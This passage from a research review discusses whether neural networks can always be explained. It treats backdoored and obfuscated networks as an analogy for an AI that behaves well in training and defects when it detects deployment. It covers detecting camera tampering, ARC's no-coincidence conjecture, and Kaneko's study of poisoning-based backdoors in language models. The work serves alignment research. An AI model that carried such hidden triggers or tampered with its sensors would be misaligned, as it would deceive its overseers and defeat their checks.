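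The game was meant as an analogy for an AI system that behaves well in training and badly when it detects that training is over. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the analogy is imperfect, since no referee picks a random trigger for such a system. They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their cryptographic construction, but find it more plausible that it would produce networks obfuscated in some informal sense.

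### Two ways to pass the same test

Paul Christiano considers a related problem in ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* (2022). A model might predict that cameras will show smiling people either because people will be happy or because someone will tamper with the cameras. If the model uses different mechanisms for the two cases, an algorithm that could tell the mechanisms apart would reveal the tampering. Christiano asks whether such an algorithm always exists.

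His example is the Fermat test for prime numbers. To test n, it picks a random number a below n and checks whether a^n leaves the remainder a when divided by n. Every prime passes. Most composite numbers fail for many choices of a, but the Carmichael numbers pass for all of them. The smallest is 561 = 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because subtracting 1 from each of its prime factors gives 2, 10 and 16, which all divide 560. So a number can pass because it is prime or because of a set of coincidences, and the test doesn't show which.

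The Rabin-Miller test can show that 561 is composite. With a = 2, 2^560 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 561, as it would if 561 were prime. Halving the exponent to 280 also leaves 1, but halving it again to 140 leaves 67, so 67 is a square root of 1 modulo 561. Modulo a prime, the only square roots of 1 are 1 and −1, so 561 is composite. Another test, a randomised version of the AKS algorithm, replaces a with a + X and checks an identity between polynomials.

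These tests support the hope that different mechanisms are always distinguishable, and Christiano knew of no clear counterexample. But he gave only about a 20% chance that some formal version of the claim is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. It would be a striking claim about all circuits, and not finding counterexamples is weak evidence while nobody can define "distinct mechanisms". He also saw no automatic way to get from the Fermat test to a better one. Mathematicians had the Fermat test long before the stronger ones, and training might find a predictor but no matching discriminator.

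If no efficient discriminator exists, interpretability can't help, because any usable understanding of the model would provide one. Developers would then need another solution, such as making it harder to corrupt the sensors than to do the task.

The backdoored circuit from 2024 comes close to a counterexample, though this application is a reconstruction. The circuit uses two clearly different mechanisms, a stored bit on x* and a keyed function everywhere else. By the same argument as before, no efficient algorithm that receives only the circuit can tell x* from an ordinary random input. Yet the attacker could immediately write down a very short discriminator, "check whether the input equals x*". Finding a discriminator can therefore be infeasible even when using one is trivial, so ARC could keep the claim that discriminators exist and give up on extracting them from finished models.

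### Watching the structure appear

Mike Winer, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, takes roughly this approach in his 2026 account of its programme. He accepts that analysing adversarially obfuscated weights would be hopeless in the worst case. He describes iO as letting observers learn nothing beyond inputs and outputs, which fits the ideal that Barak and his colleagues proved impossible rather than iO, but the backdoor theorem is enough to support his conclusion.

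Under ARC's plan to build the explanation during training, the estimator's advice string gains every fact that the model learns. If a harmful plan later depended on chemistry that people don't know, the estimator would have it too. Winer thinks extracting all such facts from a finished model is probably infeasible, but extracting them during training is likely to be possible, which would avoid having to decode an obfuscated model.

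The plan works against the cryptographic construction. Suppose a training algorithm draws K and x* from its random seed, builds f* and obfuscates it. In the Alignment Research Center's "train and explain" conjecture, the explaining algorithm receives the same seed, so it can write down K and x* before the obfuscator runs. Christiano and colleagues likewise observe that a defender with the unpunctured key would easily detect the trigger by computing the right output for the suspicious input and comparing it with the model's.

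Things are different if the hidden structure comes from outside the training run. Suppose a company downloads f* from a stranger and trains it further. The seed for the new run contains neither K nor x*, and even a complete record of the later training won't reveal them. The formal conjecture can still hold in this case, because it allows the explaining algorithm to depend on the training algorithm and so have K built in, but only the stranger could write that explaining algorithm.

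Training data can cause the same problem. If the data include an obfuscated program and the network learns to run it, the training record shows when the program entered the weights but doesn't make it easier to read. Winer exempts data poisoning from ARC's assumption that nothing has optimised the outside world to fool people. That exception could be large for a model trained on internet text or other models' outputs.

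Full access to an honest run doesn't guarantee success either. A training step can change nearly all the weights slightly, and a list of those changes doesn't describe structure. Winer says that ARC has no good way to encode structure in general and doesn't fully understand any non-trivial example of the problem. He would regard continued failure on toy examples as "a huge red flag". Obfuscation theory explains why a finished program can be harder to read than its source, but it doesn't imply that gradient descent ever produces a readable version.

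The plan is also easier for the developer to carry out than for anyone else. A developer can run the explaining algorithm while it trains its model, whereas a regulator or a user of downloaded weights usually has only the trained weights. The developer could give an auditor its code, data and seed, and the auditor could repeat the run to check that it produces the same weights. That would take about as much computation as the original training and would need exactly reproducible arithmetic. The auditor would also have to insist that the run start from freshly drawn random weights. Otherwise, a dishonest developer could supply a genuine record that begins just after the obfuscation.

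## Does every surprising behaviour have a short explanation?

Watching a network train can reveal an explanation only if one exists. ARC believes one always does, based on an idea about coincidences in pure mathematics.

Timothy Gowers (2023), in *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, asks how mathematicians can be almost certain of things that nobody has proved. One example is that π is normal, which means that every digit, pair of digits and longer block turns up as often as in a random sequence. Nobody can even rule out that all the digits beyond some point are 0 or 1. Gowers is still confident that π is normal because he thinks any bias would need a reason, and nearly all the reasons he can imagine would make the bias show up within the first million digits. The general idea is that if something in mathematics looks like an outrageous coincidence, there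 is a reason for it. Gowers calls this the no-coincidence principle.

For example, e^(π√163) is 262537412640768743.99999999999925..., which is within a trillionth of a whole number. This is because it equals 640320³ + 744 plus a series of tiny terms.

A reason can be a heuristic argument rather than a proof. The Alignment Research Center gives the example of Chebyshev's bias, which is that primes that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4 are, in a certain sense, more common than those that leave remainder 1. Mathematicians had a good heuristic argument for this even when they could prove it only by assuming strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis.

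Gowers applies his principle only to statements that are natural enough, and deciding which statements qualify is partly a matter of taste. In 2023 ARC formulated a version for circuits that is precise enough to be true or false.

### The conjecture

Since every gate in a reversible circuit can run backwards, a reversible circuit C on 3n bits permutes the 2^(3n) possible strings. Let P(C) be the property that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. The Alignment Research Center conjectures that there is a polynomial-time algorithm V, which receives C and an advice string π, such that:

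- For every C with property P, some π of length polynomial in the size of C makes V accept.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no π makes V accept.

A circuit that negates every bit has property P, because an input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n ones. Here π could be the observation that each wire passes through exactly one NOT gate, which V could check.

V only has to confirm that C has some structure that could produce property P and that random circuits lack, not prove that C has the property. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n wires unchanged and scrambles the other 2n with no visible pattern. Only 2^n different cases matter, and each has a 2^-n chance of ending in n zeros, so the circuit has property P with probability about 1/e, or 37%. ARC thinks pointing out the unchanged wires should be enough for V to accept. V would then also accept the 63% of such circuits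 that lack the property, but this is harmless because almost no random circuit leaves n wires unchanged.

ARC first considered a simpler property, that a circuit outputs 1 on every input. A verifier could test for this without any explanation, by running the circuit on a few random inputs. With property P, each relevant input has only a 2^-n chance of revealing a violation, so for large n a few random inputs will almost certainly not reveal one.

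The Alignment Research Center (ARC) also tried the idea on graphs, as its discussion of the conjecture explains. In one example, there are three groups of 10,000 points, and each pair of points from different groups is joined with probability 1/100. The expected number of triangles is a million, with a standard deviation of about 2,000, so ten million triangles would be an outrageous coincidence. A verifier that has time to read the list of edges, but not to count the triangles, can confirm such an excess given a short π. ARC proved a general version of this result, and Dmitry Vaintrob and Aryan Bhatt extended it to polygons and to permanents. ARC concluded that these settings were too simple to test the principle and moved on to circuits.

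### How unlikely is the property?

There are 2^(2n) inputs that end in n zeros. If C behaved like a random permutation, each would give an output ending in n zeros with probability 2^-n, almost independently of the others. The chance that none does is

(1 − 2^-n)^(2^(2n)) ≈ e^(−2^n).

For n = 10, about 1,024 of the 1,048,576 relevant inputs should give such an output, and the chance that none does is about 2^-1,477.

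This chance is tiny, but there are many circuits. ARC suggests random circuits with n² layers of n gates. Each gate acts on three randomly assigned wires and performs one of the 8! = 40,320 reversible operations on three bits. Multiplying the number of such circuits by the chance gives the expected number that have property P by luck.

| n | Chance of property P | Number of circuits | Expected number with P by luck |
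|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2^-1,477 | about 2^21,300 | about 2^19,800 |
| 16 | 2^-94,500 | about 2^92,700 | about 2^-1,800 |
| 20 | 2^-1,512,800 | about 2^186,100 | about 2^-1,326,600 |

At n = 10, a vast number of circuits should have the property by chance. From about n = 16, no circuit should have it by chance, so those that have it, such as the circuit that negates every bit, must have some structure that makes them unlike random permutations.

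The lucky circuits at n = 10 are consistent with the conjecture, because V can try all 1,048,576 inputs. For larger n, a circuit could plausibly have property P by luck only if it has around 2^n/log n gates. Trying all 2^(2n) inputs then takes roughly the cube of the circuit's size, which is still polynomial, so V can check the property directly.

The estimate depends on random circuits behaving like random permutations, which nobody has proved. In 1996 Gowers took a first step by showing that enough random three-bit gates produce a nearly k-wise independent permutation, meaning that for any k different inputs chosen in advance, the outputs look almost exactly like k different random strings. *Pseudorandomness Properties of Random Reversible Circuits* (Gay, He and colleagues, 2025) proves this for much shallower circuits. For fixed k, if the wires form a square grid and gates connect only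 neighbours, depth growing slightly faster than the square root of the number of wires is enough. An earlier result, in *Pseudorandom Permutations from Random Reversible Circuits* (2024), needed depth roughly proportional to the number of wires.

Circuits that are k-wise independent for a fixed k do not necessarily fool every efficient tester, since a tester can make more than k queries. But Gay and colleagues report that all known efficient attacks fail once a permutation built from such gates is nearly 4-wise independent. Other researchers conjectured in 2005 that every efficient attack fails if the permutation's deviation from 4-wise independence is exponentially small.

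Pairwise independence is enough to prove that property P is rare. The number of inputs that violate P then has mean about 2^n and variance at most about 2^n, so by Chebyshev's inequality this number is zero with probability at most about 2^-n. This argument applies to the circuits that Gay and colleagues build on a line of wires. The bound is far weaker than e^(−2^n), but for n = 20 it still means that fewer than about one circuit in a million has the property.

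The conjecture would be trivially true if its circuits used only Toffoli gates. A Toffoli gate flips its third bit when its first two are both 1, so a circuit made only of these gates leaves the all-zero string unchanged and therefore cannot have property P. ARC's gates avoid this problem because they include NOT.

### Why 99% and not 100%

An input that violates property P is easy to check, so deciding whether a circuit has the property is a coNP problem. To show that it is as hard as any other coNP problem, the Alignment Research Center turns an ordinary circuit C on n bits into a reversible circuit C′ on three n-bit blocks x, y and z. C′ flips every bit of z if C(x) = 0 and changes nothing otherwise.

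When z is all zeros, the output ends in n zeros exactly when C(x) = 1. So P(C′) holds if and only if C never outputs 1. ARC's footnote mistakenly says that P(C′) holds when C is satisfiable. The error does not affect the conclusion, because deciding whether a circuit never outputs 1 is the standard coNP-complete problem.

If V never accepted a circuit without property P, then π would be a short certificate of a coNP-complete property, and NP would equal coNP. ARC, like most complexity theorists, believes these classes differ, so it needs V to wrongly accept some circuits that lack P. Hilton compares this to a long random string of bits, where one can say with 99% confidence that between 49.9% and 50.1% of the bits are zeros, but some strings are exceptions. V may treat every exceptional circuit as possibly structured and accept it.

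This makes V's task much easier, as the circuits C′ show. They all leave 2n of their 3n wires unchanged, and almost no random circuit does, so V can accept every C′ without determining whether C ever outputs 1. Refuting the conjecture requires finding circuits that have property P but that a verifier cannot distinguish from random ones, even with the best possible advice.

Disproving the conjecture would settle two open problems by showing that NP ≠ coNP and hence that P ≠ NP. If NP equalled coNP, property P would have short certificates and the conjecture would be true. ARC suspects that a proof is impossible, because the standard axioms of mathematics probably can't rule out that some circuit has the property by an extremely unlikely coincidence. ARC says many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false.

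In *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025), de Bona proposes a way to reduce V's error rate. A false alarm is a circuit that lacks property P but that V accepts for some π. Recognising false alarms is an NP problem, and deciding whether a circuit lacks P is NP-complete, so an efficient conversion can turn every false alarm into a circuit without P and every other circuit into one with P. A stricter verifier runs V on both the original and converted circuits. Circuits with P still pass. If a fraction δ of false alarms fail the new check, the error rate falls from 1% to 1% × (1 − δ), and repeating the step reduces it further.

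The circuits grow quickly. If δ is 1/2, reducing the error rate from 1% to one in a million takes 14 rounds. If each conversion squares the circuit's size, the last circuit has the original size raised to the power 2^14 = 16,384. It is also doubtful that δ is above zero, since a mechanical procedure produces the converted circuits and V may accept all of them as structured. A commenter on *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* also saw no clear reason why the assumption should hold. Much slower growth would have the implausible consequence that NP equals coNP. If circuit size grew only polynomially with the number of digits in the error rate, the method could reduce the rate below one over the number of circuits, which would leave V with no false alarms.

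### Certificates of structure and certificates of hardness

The natural proofs barrier is no obstacle to a verifier like V. Any small circuit for a truth table certifies that the table has structure, because a checker can run the circuit on every input and compare its outputs with the table. A key can likewise certify that a table came from a pseudorandom function. Ball and Crawford-Kahrl similarly note in *How to Use Nondeterminism in Cryptography* that an attacker who can guess perfectly breaks almost any cryptographic system by guessing the key.

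Razborov and Rudich's theorem does not rule out certificates that a table has no small circuit, because it covers only tests that receive no hint about the particular table. In 1997 Rudich conjectured that hints would not help. *The Oracle Derandomization Hypothesis is False (And More) Assuming No Natural Proofs* (2025) gives a modern definition of the tests he thought impossible, as natural properties that also receive a hint. For at least half of all tables, some hint makes the test accept, but no hint makes it accept a table that has a small circuit.

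To support his conjecture, Rudich needed pseudorandom generators that are secure even against testers with hints. The usual definition doesn't work because the seed is a hint that shows a string came from the generator. His demi-bits reverse the test. To break one, a tester must accept a fair share of random strings and never accept an output of the generator, and the seed doesn't help with that. Tzameret and Zhang (2023), in *Stretching Demi-Bits and Nondeterministic-Secure Pseudorandomness*, settled a question open since 1997 by showing that such generators can be made to produce longer outputs. *Hardness of Range Avoidance* (2025) describes them as arguably the natural counterpart of ordinary generators for testers with hints.

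| What the certificate shows | Must exist for | Must not exist for | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| A table has a small circuit | Every table with a small circuit | Nearly all random tables | Exists: the circuit itself |
| A table has no small circuit | At least half of all tables | Every table with a small circuit | Impossible if Rudich is right |
| A reversible circuit has structure that could explain property P | Every circuit with property P | 99% of random circuits | ARC's conjecture |

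Rudich's conjecture is therefore compatible with ARC's. It does suggest that a method may be able to certify the structure it has found but not that there is no more to find, though this application to explanations is a reconstruction. *The Oracle Derandomization Hypothesis is False (And More) Assuming No Natural Proofs* shows that, under a slightly stronger form of Rudich's conjecture, there is a single generator for which no proof system has short proofs that any particular string is not an output, even though almost all strings are not. Jan Pich and Rahul Santhanam (2019) prove a related result without any assumption, which is that no proof system can efficiently show that random truth tables lack short proofs of hardness.

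ARC's programme does not depend on certificates of this kind, because its estimates are always open to revision. ARC hopes to make these estimates reliable by searching thoroughly enough for structure.

### The random seed as an explanation

If an efficient program produced a circuit, the random seed it used is an easy candidate for π. The argument is a reconstruction. Suppose a program turns random seeds into circuits that always have property P. Given a seed as π, V can run the program on it and accept if the result is C. Only circuits with P can pass, so almost no random circuit does. This works even if the program obfuscates its output.

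But this V handles only one program. A general V would have to accept any program together with its seed, and a program as long as C could contain C. V can rule this out by accepting only when π is a program at least 8 bits shorter than the description of C and prints C within a fixed polynomial number of steps. Fewer than 1% of circuits have such a π, because there are too few short programs, so V meets the 99% condition.

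Without the time limit, this V would also accept every circuit with property P once n is large. π could consist of a program that lists all circuits with the property in order, plus C's position in the list. Since at most about one circuit in 2^n has the property, the position takes about n bits fewer than C itself. But going through the list takes exponential time, so this V works only if every circuit with property P has a short description that is also fast to unpack, which is a much stronger claim than that a short description exists.

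ARC has reached a similar idea. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, the Alignment Research Center's Mike Winer writes that its best guess is to communicate structure through certain kinds of compression. In *Competing with sampling*, the Alignment Research Center outlines how an estimator could use it. Call a program θ efficiently compressible if a significantly shorter program can write out θ in time proportional to its length and then run it. The plan has two parts:

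1. Find an estimator that needs no explanation and works for every θ that is not efficiently compressible. ARC hopes that methods for random parameters will do this, because structure that misleads such a method should also make θ compressible.
2. For any other θ, let π be its shortest efficient compression. Check that π really produces θ, then apply the first estimator to π.

This would turn a worst-case problem into an average-case one. The estimator would never encounter unexplained structure, because π would already have used all the structure in θ to compress it.

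Winer's example is AlphaZero, a game-playing network that learned without human games. A short program containing the rules and the learning algorithm, together with a random seed, determines all its weights. But running that program repeats the whole training run, which is far too slow for an estimator. He suggests the advice might instead be a series of programs, each longer and faster than the last.

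Language models are a harder case because their recipe includes the training data, which usually take up more bits than the weights, so the recipe doesn't compress the weights. A seed is also a weak explanation of a circuit, because it shows where the circuit came from but not why its outputs never end in n zeros. ARC acknowledges that V might accept advice that doesn't naturally point to any structure.

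### What happens if V cannot read the circuit

The conjecture fails if V has to treat the circuit as a black box. The following derivation is also a reconstruction. Suppose circuits may contain a special gate that computes an arbitrary permutation f of the 3n-bit strings. V can run the gate forwards and backwards but can't look inside it. Consider circuits made up of only this gate, so that a random f replaces a random circuit.

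1. Draw f at random from all permutations with property P. By the first condition of the conjecture, some π makes V accept. Suppose V makes q queries before it does.
2. Plant some violations. Choose about 2^n of the 2^(2n) inputs that end in n zeros, and an equal number of the inputs whose outputs end in n zeros. Pair them up at random and swap their outputs. If the number of swaps has the right distribution, the result is a uniformly random permutation.
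3. Each query has a chance of at most about 2^-n of touching a swapped value. With probability at least about 1 − q/2^n, all the answers are the same as before, so V accepts the new permutation with the old π.

V therefore accepts almost every random permutation unless q is close to 2^n. For n = 100, a verifier that makes 10^12 queries would wrongly accept all but about one in 10^18 of them. The length of π makes no difference, because even if π contained the entire table of f, V could check only q of its values.

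A proof of ARC's conjecture must therefore use the circuit's code, just as the proof that IP = PSPACE uses the formula. But the black-box result is not evidence against the conjecture. Specifying an arbitrary permutation of 3n-bit strings takes about 3n · 2^(3n) bits, so there are more than enough permutations for some to have property P by luck. Small circuits take far fewer bits to specify, so there are too few of them to expect that any has P by luck.

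### Are some facts true for no reason?

In the discussion of the Alignment Research Center's post, a critic argued that the general principle is almost certainly false. Some mathematical patterns hold for a very long time and then break, and Gödel showed that some short statements have only astronomically long proofs. The critic also cited Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility, according to which we can learn what many simple systems do only by running them. If a cellular automaton, such as the Game of Life, stops after exactly 100 steps, there may be no further reason why.

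ARC replied that a reason may be a heuristic argument rather than a proof, so the length of proofs is not decisive. Hilton answered the automaton example by counting the bits needed to specify a system. If it takes 10 bits, there are 1,024 possible systems, and about 10 of them should show a behaviour that has a 1% chance of occurring. Those 10 cases need no explanation. A behaviour needs a reason only when its probability is far less than one in the number of possible systems, which here is 1 in 1,024. ARC chose property P because, for large n, no circuit of moderate size should have it by chance. This test replaces Gowers's requirement that a statement be natural.

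The critic still objected that any system of heuristic arguments would have its own Gödel statements, which are true but which the system cannot establish, and that these would look like coincidences. The circuits C′ suggest a partial answer that ARC did not give. Let C(x) check whether x encodes a proof of a contradiction in standard mathematics. If mathematics is consistent, C never outputs 1 and C′ has property P, but no one can prove this for all n from the standard axioms. V can still accept C′ because of its unchanged wires. A Gödel statement would refute the conjecture only if it could be written as a circuit with no visible structure, and nobody has shown how to do that.

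Another commenter asked why a circuit drawn at random from all those with property P should have a short explanation. ARC had tried this with small circuits, and the reason they had P was obvious from looking at them. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the smallest circuits with a property may well be the simplest, and larger circuits have more room for complicated mechanisms.

*Hard Proofs and Good Reasons* (2024) compares Gowers's account with theorems about how hard it is to find proofs, and argues that mathematicians' experience should seem strange on the usual picture. The statements mathematicians choose to study may be true for unusually accessible reasons. If so, mathematicians' experience is a poor guide to arbitrary circuits, and perhaps to neural networks, which nobody selects for having elegant explanations.

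ARC cares about the conjecture because trained networks also do something very surprising, which is to predict their training data far better than random networks would. ARC says that it might stop believing networks are explainable in its sense, and change direction, if the conjecture were false for a substantial reason. Even if the conjecture is true, the explanations could be disappointing. One commenter asked whether saying that a network had stored a compressed table of its training data and interpolated between the entries would count as an explanation. ARC answered that its explanations would contain learned facts, such as that "Obama" usually follows "Barack". The commenter objected that such facts would not rule out harmful interactions between them. To do that, an estimator would have to work out the combined effect of the facts in π, whereas V only has to accept or reject.

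## Does training produce networks that resist explanation?

In the natural proofs and obfuscation arguments, a designer who knows a secret writes it into the weights of the networks that defeat explanation methods. Companies instead start from random weights and adjust them until the network predicts its training data well. If this process can't find the cryptographic networks, those networks don't matter to people who only want to explain trained ones. There is a good argument that it can't, at least when training uses only inputs and outputs.

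### Training as an attack on a cipher

No efficient training procedure, given only examples of a pseudorandom function with a secret key, can produce a network that predicts even 51% of the function's one-bit outputs on new inputs. If one could, anyone could use it to tell the function from a truly random one, which by definition no efficient test can do. They would train a network on the unknown function's outputs and test it on 100,000 new inputs. If the function were pseudorandom, the network would get about 51,000 right. If it were truly random, its outputs on new inputs would be independent of the earlier ones, so the network would get about 50,000 right, give or take 160.

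In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) considers an attacker who installs a backdoor by adding examples to the training data, so that the model misbehaves whenever an input satisfies a secret rule. Kaneko proves that if only the labels of these examples depend on the rule, the training procedure is itself a learning algorithm for the rule. The attacker therefore can't install an unlearnable rule, and if the rule is learnable, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker can reconstruct it by rerunning the training.

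Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two rules of the same form, each dependent on a secret key. When the key was a single secret position, the attack and the reconstruction improved together as the number of examples grew. When the key was fully random, finding the rule amounted to a standard lattice problem, and both attacker and defender did no better than chance.

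The defender in this theorem receives a copy of the rule but no account of how the model applies it. The defender also needs examples of triggers, which may be hard to get in practice.

### How simple an unlearnable network can be

Training can't find some functions that very small networks can compute. *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* (Kearns and Valiant, 1994) treats an eavesdropper as a learning algorithm. In public-key encryption anyone can encrypt, so she can make as many pairs of messages and ciphertexts as she likes. Each pair is an example of the decryption function, which a small circuit containing the private key can compute. If she could learn this function from her examples, she could read other people's messages.

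Kearns and Valiant adapted the decryption function of RSA, a widely used encryption system, so that constant-depth threshold circuits could compute it. An efficient algorithm that learned all such circuits, even with accuracy slightly better than guessing, would break RSA. The result holds whatever form the algorithm's answer takes, so training a larger network or one with a different architecture wouldn't avoid it.

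*From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning* (Daniely and Vardi, 2021) needs only one layer of ReLUs. It uses a generator in which each output bit depends on a constant number k of seed bits, a kind also used to construct obfuscators. Each input to the network specifies k positions in the secret seed, and the correct output is a fixed function P of the seed bits at those positions. A network with the seed in its weights can compute this with one ReLU for each pattern of k bits on which P outputs 1, which is at most 32 ReLUs when k is 5.

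A learner for such networks would break the generator:

1. Take a list of position sets, each with a bit. The bits come either from the generator or from coin tosses.
2. Run the learner on part of the list and test its answer on the rest.
3. If the answer is mostly right, the bits came from the generator. If it is wrong about half the time, they were coin tosses.

Networks in practice often take real numbers as inputs instead of bits. Daniely and Vardi also prove that three layers of ReLUs are hard to learn when the inputs follow a normal distribution. Their proof treats the sign of each coordinate as a bit. A ReLU network can't compute the sign exactly when a coordinate is near zero, so it also computes a penalty that becomes large when any coordinate is too close to zero. Subtracting the penalty before the last ReLU makes the output 0 wherever the signs are unreliable. Someone with examples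 on bits can then convert them into examples on real numbers without knowing the secret.

Chen, Gollakota and colleagues (2022), in *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, show that two hidden layers are enough for hardness, assuming that a lattice problem called learning with rounding is hard. They also show that some ReLU networks of constant depth cannot be learned efficiently even when the learner chooses its own inputs, if either learning with errors or a standard problem related to discrete logarithms is hard. With a single hidden layer, however, a learner that chooses its inputs can learn the network efficiently. For learners that only receive random examples, *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2024) proves hardness even for one hidden layer, if the outputs contain a little random noise and another lattice-type assumption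 holds.

The 3-SAT algorithms of 2026 do not undermine these results. Strassle and Subercaseaux (2026), in *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time*, use them to simulate t nondeterministic steps in 2^O(t/√log t) deterministic steps. This simulation can replace guessing a seed or a key, but it takes far longer than polynomial time, and Daniely and Vardi assume only that no polynomial-time attack works.

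These theorems all concern specially constructed functions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that they imply only that some assumption about the data is necessary, not that practical networks can't be learned. This is enough for the hopeful argument, which claims only that training can't find the cryptographic functions. But for the networks that training does find, the argument supports only the conclusion that some efficient algorithm can learn their functions from the same kind of data.

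### What gradient descent can imitate

Gradient descent might be weaker than the best efficient algorithm, in which case training would avoid even more functions. The standard example is the parity of a secret subset of n input bits. An algorithm that solves linear equations can find the subset from slightly more than n examples. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, prove that gradient descent fails to learn the parity if each step averages over all inputs and adds a tiny amount of noise. For large n, even 2^(n/10) steps are not enough to do noticeably better than guessing. Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so the average gradient hardly depends on which subset is secret, and the noise hides the small differences.

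Stochastic gradient descent, which uses one example or a small batch at a time, doesn't average these details away. Abbe and Sandon prove that, with one example at a time, it can match the accuracy of any efficient algorithm that learns from random examples, up to an error that vanishes as n grows. The starting weights must be specially chosen, but they don't depend on which function the network is to learn. In effect, they set up the network to run the other learning algorithm, using changes in its weights as memory.

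This weakens the hopeful argument, although the following application is a reconstruction. A learning algorithm can, in polynomial time, fit a simple function to the examples, obfuscate the resulting circuit and erase everything else. The obfuscator needs random bits, which Abbe and Sandon's construction supplies with each example. Stochastic gradient descent would carry out this procedure if it started from the right weights, and the final network would compute an easily learnable function in an unreadable way. So any theorem showing that gradient descent always avoids obfuscated networks would have to restrict the starting weights.

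Nobody trains networks from such starting weights, and Abbe and Sandon see no obvious practical reason to. They conjecture that training from random weights is much weaker. They expect both kinds of gradient descent to fail within any polynomial number of steps if the outputs of random networks have almost no correlation with the target function.

Experiments on smaller parities are consistent with this. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), Boaz Barak and colleagues trained ordinary networks on parities of k out of n bits. The number of training steps needed grew roughly as n raised to a power proportional to k. With 50 input bits, there are 19,600 subsets of three bits, which is manageable, but about 10^14 subsets of 25 bits. The error stayed flat for a long time and then fell suddenly, but the weights had been moving towards the secret bits throughout the flat period. Someone with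 the full training record could therefore see the structure before it affected performance.

### How a key can still reach the weights

The hopeful argument assumes that training uses only typical inputs and their outputs. Kaneko lists several other ways a secret could get into the network, including direct edits to the weights, the random choices made during training, and training inputs chosen using knowledge of the secret.

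A function's own outputs can also reveal its key. For example, a function could be built to output the i-th bit of a 128-bit key on the i-th of 128 special inputs, and F with that key on all other inputs. Someone who sees only uniformly random 128-bit inputs will almost certainly never see a special one, so the function looks random to them. But if half the training examples use special inputs, every bit of the key will have appeared after about 1,400 examples on average, and a learning algorithm can then compute the function on every input. By Abbe and Sandon's theorem, gradient descent can do the same from suitable starting weights. Whether the function is learnable depends on the training data, so a function found by training can still look random to a tester with different data.

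Intermediate steps are a more realistic source of leaks, because developers often train language models on worked solutions. Magen, Joshi and Vardi (2026), in *The Surprising Expressivity of a Single Neuron with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought*, study this with a single neuron that repeatedly takes the text so far as input and appends its output. They show that one neuron can simulate a circuit with s gates and n inputs, using on the order of ns + s² weights and s² steps. An efficient algorithm can learn the neuron from examples that include every step, even if the neuron carries out an arbitrary polynomial-time computation. If the examples include only the final answers, learning is hard, assuming one-way functions exist.

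Magen and colleagues recorded all the internal activations of an image classifier and trained a single neuron to reproduce them step by step. The neuron agreed with the classifier on about 99% of test images.

A language model could therefore learn a pseudorandom function from complete calculations of its values. But the same calculations would help anyone trying to explain the model. For example, if the function starts by XORing the input with the key, then XORing an input with the first intermediate result reveals the key. The explainer needs access to the calculations, and they must include every step. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) notes that it is harder to establish what is learnable when the steps come from several sources that reason in different ways.

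### Finding explanations alongside the network

A learnable function can have a tangled implementation even without cryptography. No function is easier to learn than one that always outputs TRUE, but a network can compute it through thousands of parts that cancel each other out. Results about learnability apply to functions, so they don't determine which of the many networks that compute a given function will result from training.

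Christiano argued for the Alignment Research Center in 2022 that finding an explanation of a network should take no longer than finding the network itself. Suppose that a behaviour of GPT-3, such as the tendency of "happy" and "smile" to appear together, has an explanation no larger than the model's 175 billion parameters. If developers had found the model by trying every possible setting of its parameters, trying every possible explanation of that size would take no longer.

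Real training improves a network gradually, so the argument has to work step by step. Local search, for example, tries random small changes to the network and keeps those that help. If there is already a good explanation of the current network, the next improvement means the explanation needs updating, and the argument requires this update to be no larger than the change to the network. A random search finds a 10-bit change to the network after about 1,000 attempts, but it needs about a billion attempts to find a 30-bit update to the explanation. Gradient descent is harder to analyse, but Christiano thought an argument for local search would very plausibly extend to it.

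Gliders in the Game of Life show that explanations are not always smaller than models. Christiano answered that a search using as much computation as the simulation would find the gliders too. A rough calculation supports this. A glider fits into a 3-by-3 square and has 16 forms, counting its directions and stages of movement. If each cell is equally likely to be on or off, a given 5-by-5 square contains a glider with an empty border with probability 16/2^25, or about one in two million. A random grid of 100 million cells therefore starts with about 50 such gliders, and a search through the same number of random cells would find about as many.

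But the answer covers only patterns that arise by chance while the model runs. Training can build a mechanism over a million small steps that a random search would never find. The explanation has to be updated as the network changes throughout training, and if those updates ever lag, the next one may be very large. The parity experiments are mildly encouraging because the weights changed gradually even though performance jumped.

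Christiano, who returned to ARC as executive director in August 2026, describes its programme in *Returning to ARC* as two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it, which he gives a "less than 50-50" chance. He calls the second bet a hypothesis about scaling laws, meaning how the difficulty of explaining grows compared with the difficulty of finding. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete, and thinks that if the programme fails, this may well become clear within 6 to 12 months.

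His main reason for optimism is the history of mathematics. Mathematicians have found thousands of surprising phenomena by hand and have reliably explained them by hand. Gradient descent now finds much more complex phenomena, so perhaps it can explain them too. But gradient descent trains a network by improving a clear measure of success, which is how well the network predicts the data. ARC doesn't yet have such a measure for explanations, so nobody can run the equivalent search and see how the computation it needs grows.

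### Transformers that predict random number generators

Pseudorandom number generators offer a way to study finding and explaining together. Researchers know exactly what structure is in the data, can make it harder to find, and can look inside a network that has found it. Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025), in *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, began with linear congruential generators, which produce each number from the previous one by the rule

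x_next = (a·x + c) mod m.

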